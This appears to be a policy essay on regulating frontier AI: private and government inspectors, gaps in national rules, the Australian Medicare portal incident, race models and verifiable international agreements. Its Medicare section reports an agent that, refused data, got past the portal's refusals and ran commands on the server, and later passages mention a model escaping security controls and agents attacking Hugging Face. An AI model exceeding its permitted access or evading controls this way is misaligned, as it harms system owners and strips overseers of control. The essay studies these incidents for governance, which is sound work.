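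*Both eyes open* (2023) used a game-theory model to compare ways a government could reward private regulators. It found that paying them only when they catch unsafe conduct can backfire, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators look. It recommends paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. The model does not include collusion between regulators and developers, and the paper warns that a developer racing to be first may offer a regulator more than any government would.

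For catastrophic risks, the government may not learn that a private regulator has failed until after the catastrophe. It can compare regulators of car safety by counting accidents, but it can't wait for several engineered pandemics to compare regulators of AI. It would have to repeat some of the tests itself, which takes the same scarce experts that the scheme was supposed to reduce its need for.

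#### Inspectors who work for the government

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The plants' owners pay for most of the agency's work through fees, but they can't choose or dismiss an inspector.

A similar scheme for frontier developers would be cheap. Twenty inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year per developer, about what Anthropic earned every 70 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Inspecting five developers would cost $30 million a year, twice CAISI's current funding. Congress would have to give the inspectors a right of entry, and the government would have to recruit 100 experts, many of them from the companies they would inspect.

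## Where do national rules stop working?

A national rule can fail in scope or in reach. It fails in scope when its text doesn't cover what the developer did, and lawmakers can fix this by amending the rule. It fails in reach when it covers the conduct, but the people, records and money are in another country, so the government can't investigate or punish the developer without that country's help.

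### Models that only the developer uses

Many AI rules apply once a developer sells or releases a model. But the developer may use the model internally for months before that, and the model can do harm during that time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website while running on a model that OpenAI had not released.

The EU AI Act is unclear about whether it covers AI that developers use only internally, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act covers providers that put an AI system "into service", which includes using it themselves in the EU. But it exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's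 rights. A developer that uses one model to help build the next could claim this last exclusion, and the Commission could reply that the next model is a product and the internal use is essential to it.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but only for catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Most of the incidents that developers must report also involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the Australian incident would probably not have qualified. New York's similar law probably has the same gap.

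Lawmakers could impose duties on developers when they train a model or use it internally, for instance by requiring tests before more than a few hundred employees may use it. Such a rule is easy to write but expensive to enforce, because officials would have to monitor work inside the laboratory. If lawmakers set the threshold too low, researchers would have to wait for approval of ordinary experiments.

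### Training in another country

Getty Images, an American photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 for copying millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had its headquarters in London, but Getty could not show that any of the training had taken place in Britain, and it dropped the claim over training during the trial in June 2025. It argued instead that the finished model was an illegal copy imported into Britain. The High Court rejected this in November because the model does not store the photographs. Getty won a narrow trademark claim over its watermarks and later got permission to appeal. So a British company avoided a ruling on whether its training had broken British copyright law because the computers were abroad.

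Parliament could make the sale of a model in Britain conditional on how the developer trained it, wherever that happened. Officials would then need training records from abroad, and a developer that disliked the rule could withhold its product, as several have done in Europe.

Australia might have to weaken its copyright law to bring AI developers within reach of its other rules. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that copyright owners accuse AI companies of having trained on Australian material overseas without consent. OpenAI and Anthropic say that Australia must change its copyright law if it wants them to train there. Australian cybersecurity agencies want local training because they expect it to give the government "access and influence" over leading models.

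### Copies that nobody can recall

A government can order a developer to stop offering an open-weight model, but the developer can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model it had helped develop, from its Hugging Face page. Other users then uploaded copies to the same site.

Open weights also let people keep using a model after a regulator acts against its developer. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company told the regulator that European law did not apply. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the company's R1 model. Within weeks the American company Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid and published the new version. Someone else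 could use similar retraining to remove a model's safeguards against helping with weapons.

The EU's rules barely cover people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this. A lower threshold would formally cover these people, but it would also burden many small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, and anonymous users could ignore it.

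A government has the most control before release, when it can require the developer to test what the model does after someone has removed its safeguards. This requirement will delay some useful models and keep others closed. It also does not bind a developer that publishes from a country without such a rule. Very large models are a partial exception, because one copy can fill a server with eight advanced chips. Most users would have to rent that server, and their government could place legal requirements on the cloud company.

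### Fines that go unpaid

Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking privacy law. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed the French order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, and the privacy group noyb complained in 2025 that the company was ignoring European authorities.

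Lancieri and colleagues expect partial evasion of national rules, especially where enforcement depends on cooperation between countries. American courts, for example, traditionally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments.

Clearview had almost nothing in Europe to lose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have offices, staff and paying customers there, so they are much easier to fine. A Chinese developer that only publishes open weights is more like Clearview. The AI Act requires it to appoint a representative in the EU only if its model poses systemic risk, and even then any fine falls on the developer, not the representative.

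A host government could require every developer to keep a subsidiary or a deposit in the country. Trade agreements often forbid such requirements, and a government can threaten local staff to put pressure on the company. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition group's voting app after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. A democracy that demands local staff also has a harder time objecting when other countries do the same.

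Some Europeans are trying to hold Clearview's managers personally responsible. The Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold the directors liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria. These efforts could make travel to Europe risky for the managers, but they don't collect the fines.

### Choosing the regulator

Under the GDPR, the regulator of the country where a company has its main European office leads most cross-border privacy cases against it. Google, Meta and X have theirs in Ireland. OpenAI established its own there in February 2024, while Italy's regulator was investigating it. When the Italian regulator finished its case that December, it referred any continuing violations to the Irish regulator.

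Some evidence supports the claim that technology companies captured the Irish regulator. In December 2020 the regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million, and the next year a board of all the EU's privacy regulators made it raise the fine, which came to €225 million. In 2023 the board made it fine Meta €1.2 billion in a case where it had proposed no fine. But in August 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court for training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months. A fully captured regulator would be unlikely to bring that case, and few other regulators have changed what a frontier developer trains on.

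The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission enforces those rules itself. But this means a government that wants leniency for its developers needs to pressure only one institution.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in San Francisco), it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

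The portal also refused some requests, but the agent found a way to send instructions to the server through the public interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

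Nobody in Australia noticed the incident. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September.

| Delay | Length | Who could have shortened it |
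|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | OpenAI or Services Australia, with better monitoring |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Services Australia |

A reporting deadline affects only the second delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it internally, the email would have arrived about 26 days earlier, but the breach would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days.

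Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other websites appeared to be "entirely normal". According to the documents released in November, one of those websites belonged to the institute whose non-public data the agent had tried to get. Ministers presumably had little information at first besides OpenAI's account.

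A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

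Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests. This allowed it to tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. OpenAI changed its conduct before Australia passed any new law. But Australia probably deserves only part of the credit, since the review began after the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

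#### What could Australia compel?

Australia could compel very little. Its parliamentary committees can't force someone in California to testify, so Kwon appeared voluntarily. The emails that revealed the timeline came from the government's files, not OpenAI's.

Several experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Such intent and knowledge are hard to prove against a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news digest compiled partly by AI, says federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

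An investigation would also have needed evidence from San Francisco. An agreement with the United States lets Australian authorities demand some data directly from American communications companies, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. The maximum for the basic access offence is two years, so police would probably have had to ask the US government for help getting OpenAI's training logs.

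Australia's data-breach law also did not require OpenAI to report anything. Only the organisation that holds the data has to report a breach, and only when it involves personal information. The government was unsure whether its laws were adequate. In its *Terms of Reference*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked a rapid review to examine offences, penalties, enforcement and AI companies' duty to notify.

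OpenAI had commercial reasons to cooperate anyway. It wanted a change in copyright law, and it had announced plans for a large data centre in Sydney. A developer that wanted nothing from Australia might have stayed silent.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that can impose "significant penalties" on developers that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027. The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

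Such an offence would remove the need to prove that the company intended the breach, but it would not give Australian police access to a laboratory in California. AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine these companies enough. Criminal liability would matter most to executives who live in Australia or travel there.

A harsh penalty could also discourage reporting. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million for a breach it reports, and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught if it hides the breach. Hiding it is then cheaper on average unless the total penalty for a hidden breach exceeds $100 million. The review recommends looking at protections for developers that report on time, which would help encourage reporting but would also spare some negligent developers.

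The Australian government can secure its own websites without anyone else's permission. It plans to move the portal's data to a better-protected site and disconnect systems that don't need the internet. Taxpayers will pay for this, but it will also protect them from human hackers and from developers that never report anything.

### What better drafting can fix

| Failure | What new wording can do | What may still need another state's help |
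|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Attach duties to training and internal use | Inspecting a laboratory abroad |
| Training abroad | Make sales conditional on how the developer trained the model | Checking the training records |
| Open weights | Require tests before release | Stopping a release from another country |
| Unpaid fines | Require a local deposit or subsidiary | Collecting from a firm that has neither |
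| Lenient lead regulator | Move enforcement to a central body | Nothing, within the EU |
| Harm from abroad | Set a deadline for reports | Investigating a developer that stays silent |

The middle column is most useful to a home government, because the laboratory, records and managers are on its territory. The US government or California could cover internal deployment with a short amendment and send inspectors the same week. Australia could pass the same amendment, but it would still have to find out what a model in San Francisco is doing.

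Extending rules abroad also adds to the fragmentation that Lancieri and colleagues describe as the price of reducing regulatory arbitrage.

### Can developers simply relocate?

Opponents of strict rules often warn that developers will leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California, whose attorney general was reviewing the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The next month the attorney general let the restructuring proceed and said OpenAI had committed to staying.

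Staff are the hardest part of a developer to move. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it kept the laboratory in London, although it could have afforded to move everyone to California. Anthropic would have to persuade about 5,300 people to move, and rivals in San Francisco would hire those who refused.

Data centres make it harder for their owners to leave a country than for the developers that rent them. Anthropic could in principle move its offices abroad and keep training on the same American machines, but the machines and the model would remain under American law. Replacing the machines would be slow, and on the earlier estimate a one-year delay to a one-gigawatt site costs more than $5 billion. Anthropic could reduce this loss by using the old site until the new one was ready, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing.

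Reincorporating abroad would not achieve much either. American tax law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent. If the shares stayed on the Nasdaq, American disclosure rules would still apply. The US government could also use export controls to stop the developer from sending its model abroad, and the June directive shows how quickly it can act. Even Manus, a far smaller company, remained exposed to action by Beijing after it moved to Singapore.

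Moving between American states is easier than moving abroad because nothing has to be exported and investors and suppliers can stay where they are. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would move its headquarters to Texas, but the company kept its large factory near Los Angeles.

Developers can move a single activity, such as a training run or the European office that determines their privacy regulator, much more easily than the whole company, because their engineers can stay in San Francisco. The threat to leave is therefore weak against the US government and much stronger against a host government that wants to regulate training, especially one like Australia that is still trying to attract it.

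## Does rivalry between countries weaken the rules, and can agreements help?

A government can inspect its own developers and order them to stop, but it may hold back because it expects a foreign rival not to restrain its developers. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told CBS News in September 2026, "If we just pause all development, they [China] will race ahead", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

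### The race argument

The race argument applies even to a government that would like every country to be careful. Suppose the United States and China each choose between careful and fast development. Leading is worth 10 to a country, being level is worth 6, trailing is worth 2, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each country that goes fast adds 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster. These numbers are invented, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

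| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| United States careful | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| United States fast | 8, 1.6 | 3.6, 3.6 |

The United States gains by going fast whether China goes fast (3.6 instead of 1.6) or not (8 instead of 6). China faces the same choice, so both go fast and each gets 3.6, although each would get 6 if neither went fast.

This result depends on how dangerous fast development is. If each country that moved fast raised the chance of disaster by more than 40 percentage points, each would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did, and neither would need a treaty. If moving fast added no danger, a treaty would not benefit them. Agreements help most between these extremes, and governments that disagree about whether to race may do so because they estimate the danger differently.

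*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, replaces the two choices with a scale of safety from 0 to 1. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses its level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the level the winner chose, and if the system is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

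Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This gives the follower an expected payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore cuts its safety when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose more safety than that without being undercut. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winning system is safe only 30 percent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, it is safe 60 percent of the time.

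A longer lead and less hostility both make the leader more careful in this model. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger. Better information about the teams' abilities can increase it too, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to take risks.

The model assumes that there is a single race with one winner and that safety always slows developers down. The second assumption is too strong for some kinds of safety. Sacks himself wrote that after the Hugging Face attack it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some power for reliability, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). But customers are less likely to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

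### When a weak rule is worse than none

A government that worries about a foreign rival may still regulate the companies that use AI, because doing so does not seem to slow its own AI developers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how such regulation can reduce safety. In their game, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a second company, here called the adapter, turns it into a product. Both companies can make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

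The example below uses the simplest version of the game, with invented numbers. Each unit of safety earns 2 in revenue, which the companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
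| Model must reach 0.6, product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Under the weak rule, the adapter can't sell the product until it reaches a safety level of 0.9, and it still makes a small profit if it does all the safety work itself. The developer knows this, so it contributes nothing to safety and takes half the revenue. A stricter rule on the adapter alone, above 1.0, would raise safety but leave the adapter with no profit. When the rule binds both companies, the product is safer and each earns more than with no rule, because each can count on the other's contribution.

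The model assumes that rules are strictly enforced and that either company can make up for safety work the other leaves out. A hospital software firm can add checks to its product, but it can't do much about an AI model's knowledge of pathogens or the security of the developer's weights. A rule that covers only the companies adapting the AI would fail to address those dangers, even if the developer did not cut back on safety.

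### What a delay does to a lead

Suppose the United States leads China by four months, close to the measured gap between open and closed models, and China keeps its pace. A six-week halt that only American developers observe would use up about 35 percent of the lead, and three such halts would use up all of it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the American lead higher, at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week halt would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead that long.

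These figures apply to a halt in development. A developer that only postpones a release can keep training and using its best model internally, so it loses sales but little of its technical lead. The race argument is therefore weakest against short reviews before release, the kind of rule the US government has used most.

A rival that trains its models on answers from the leader's models can follow a few months behind at almost any speed the leader sets, so going faster does little to widen the gap. If the leader stops, the rival catches up but then has nothing left to copy.

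If the rival steals the model's weights, the lead may disappear overnight, although the thief still needs chips to run them. If the chance of theft is 50 percent, a four-month lead becomes an expected lead of two months. Spending six weeks on security shortens the lead to about 11 weeks, but the expected lead still grows if the work cuts the chance of theft below about 23 percent. On these numbers, a government that cares only about beating China should sometimes order a delay.

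### Do developers slow down alone?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues would predict this, since the firm made its caution depend on its lead.

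Later events fit the race argument less well. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models after one evaded security controls to reach the internet, and said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to at least January. If a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also no longer uses it for research on more capable models during its first 14 days. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

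Anthropic's delay may set the company back less than it sounds. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei acknowledged they would make up for part of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins. The article still treats some delay as real, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

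A firm can slow down alone despite competition. But these pauses lasted weeks, and the firms chose when to end them, so they are weak evidence that a developer would wait a year while a rival overtook it.

### What Amodei and Altman asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI progress: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed embedded evaluators, common limits for developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

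The sequel is more specific about the law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but lists five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

- developers assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents;
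- government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use;
- every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators;
- a much more capable model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency can extend the wait;
- an agency such as CAISSI blocks models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

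Amodei proposes no values for those thresholds. Even so, this law would reach training and internal deployment, which Washington has barely touched.

Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. They wanted new safeguards before systems cross each threshold, and common standards so that firms taking longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones.

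These requests support part of the race argument. Both firms have slowed down on their own, yet both say they need rules that bind their competitors. Amodei's reason is that one firm that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

#### Is this regulatory capture?

Sacks had answered the September essay within a day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded their preferred rules first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he objected to a bill that Anthropic had drafted. He objected because the bill counted any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier and would eventually cover start-ups. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that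 audits would burden small companies most, and that the September essay did not mention product liability.

Amodei has since answered some of this. Anthropic delayed its own training before any law required it. His proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, and in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that complying with it should not protect them from lawsuits. The waiting period would also be an odd way to keep newcomers out, since it binds whoever has just advanced the frontier, while firms that are catching up can keep using older models.

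Sacks's argument about the threshold is stronger. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more firms every year, so the law would need a revenue test like California's or regular updates. But his advice to the two firms is hard to reconcile with the warning about China he gave a day later. If they slowed down voluntarily, the United States would lose about as much of its lead as if Congress had ordered it.

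### What could Washington and Beijing agree?

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If the United States leads by six to 12 months, it can't gain that much time alone unless export controls lengthen the lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the world needs many years, and therefore a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and to resume slowly if Beijing seems determined to race. In the table above, the United States would be accepting 1.6 for a while in the hope of reaching 6.

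The two governments have so far agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, both announced in September 2026. Neither requires developers to do anything, but a warning through the channel about an escaped AI agent could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying a later deal.

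### Clubs of allies

A club of allies could set a common condition for selling to any of its members. On the earlier figures, a condition in a market that supplies 11.5 percent of a model's earnings can delay its worldwide release by at most six weeks. Foreign customers supplied a little over a third of Anthropic's 2025 sales, so a club of every foreign government could in principle delay a release by about 17 weeks. But each member would be tempted to leave, because it could then have the new model at once.

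*Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by saanyaojha, says Amodei has proposed a different club, a coalition of democracies that would coordinate on chips, export controls and safety standards. With the United States as a member, it could cover training as well as sales. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a club built to exclude others weakens democracies' standing as rule-makers, and that such large risks must also be governed outside the club. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification. A small club could still be a useful first step if it wrote standards that China might later accept.

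### Can firms make a pact themselves?

American competition law is an obstacle to a joint pause by AI developers. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts applying the Sherman Act treat most agreements between competitors flexibly, but usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing the reasons for them. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, and safety may be no defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

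A developer that pauses on its own breaks no competition law. The legal risk is higher if developers each sign a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses, and highest if they promise one another to stop. Felstead notes that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pact effective also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Officials disagree with some developers about whether antitrust law needs to change. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of firms that seek both regulation and an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division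 thought existing law left room for safety work. He pointed to a 2014 statement that allows firms to share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models.

Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty by ordering each developer to stop at a given threshold, since developers that obey a law are not conspiring. This is a good reply to Sacks's claim that the two firms need no help from Washington, because they may need a law to slow down together, even though each can do so alone.

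### What happened to the global minimum tax

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits. If a country taxed a subsidiary less, the parent company's home government could collect the difference. If the home government did not, other countries where the company operated could.

The United States never adopted these rules. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied them to American companies. That June the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the plan. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026, on the grounds that the United States had its own minimum taxes.

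The agreement still led countries including Ireland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to introduce 15 percent minimum taxes at home, which American companies must pay on profits they earn there. The exemption removed the part that let foreign governments tax profits an American company earned outside their borders.

An AI agreement could go the same way. Host governments would keep whatever sales conditions they can enforce in their own territory, but Washington could demand that training in California be exempt from foreign checks, arguing that the White House Accord already covers it. An exemption would do more damage here than in taxation, because most of the leading developers are American.

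### What the parties must be able to verify

Suppose the United States and China agree to be careful, and one of them cheats. In the earlier table, the cheater gets 8 if nobody notices and 3.6 if the other side finds out early and speeds up too. A country gains by cheating only if the chance of early discovery is below about 45 percent. An inspection that finds the violation a year later would be useless if the cheater needs four months to take the lead.

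| Promise | What the other side must be able to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Where the large data centres are, how many chips they hold, and what they run | Electricity use shows that chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model |
| No model above a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Results from testers whom both sides trust | Tests on weapons and hacking can reveal secrets |
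| A waiting period before a model helps build the next one | Records of the model's internal use | Safety work and capability research can look alike |
| Protection of weights | Results of attempted break-ins | Details of the defences would help a thief |

The parties must also agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, conditions that Felstead takes from Anthropic's essay on the subject. Inspectors should reveal as little as possible about how capable each side's models are, because Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Inspectors could report only whether each side had kept its promise. A limit on very large training runs is probably the easiest to start with, because a data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity is hard to hide, and inspectors can count its chips without seeing a model.
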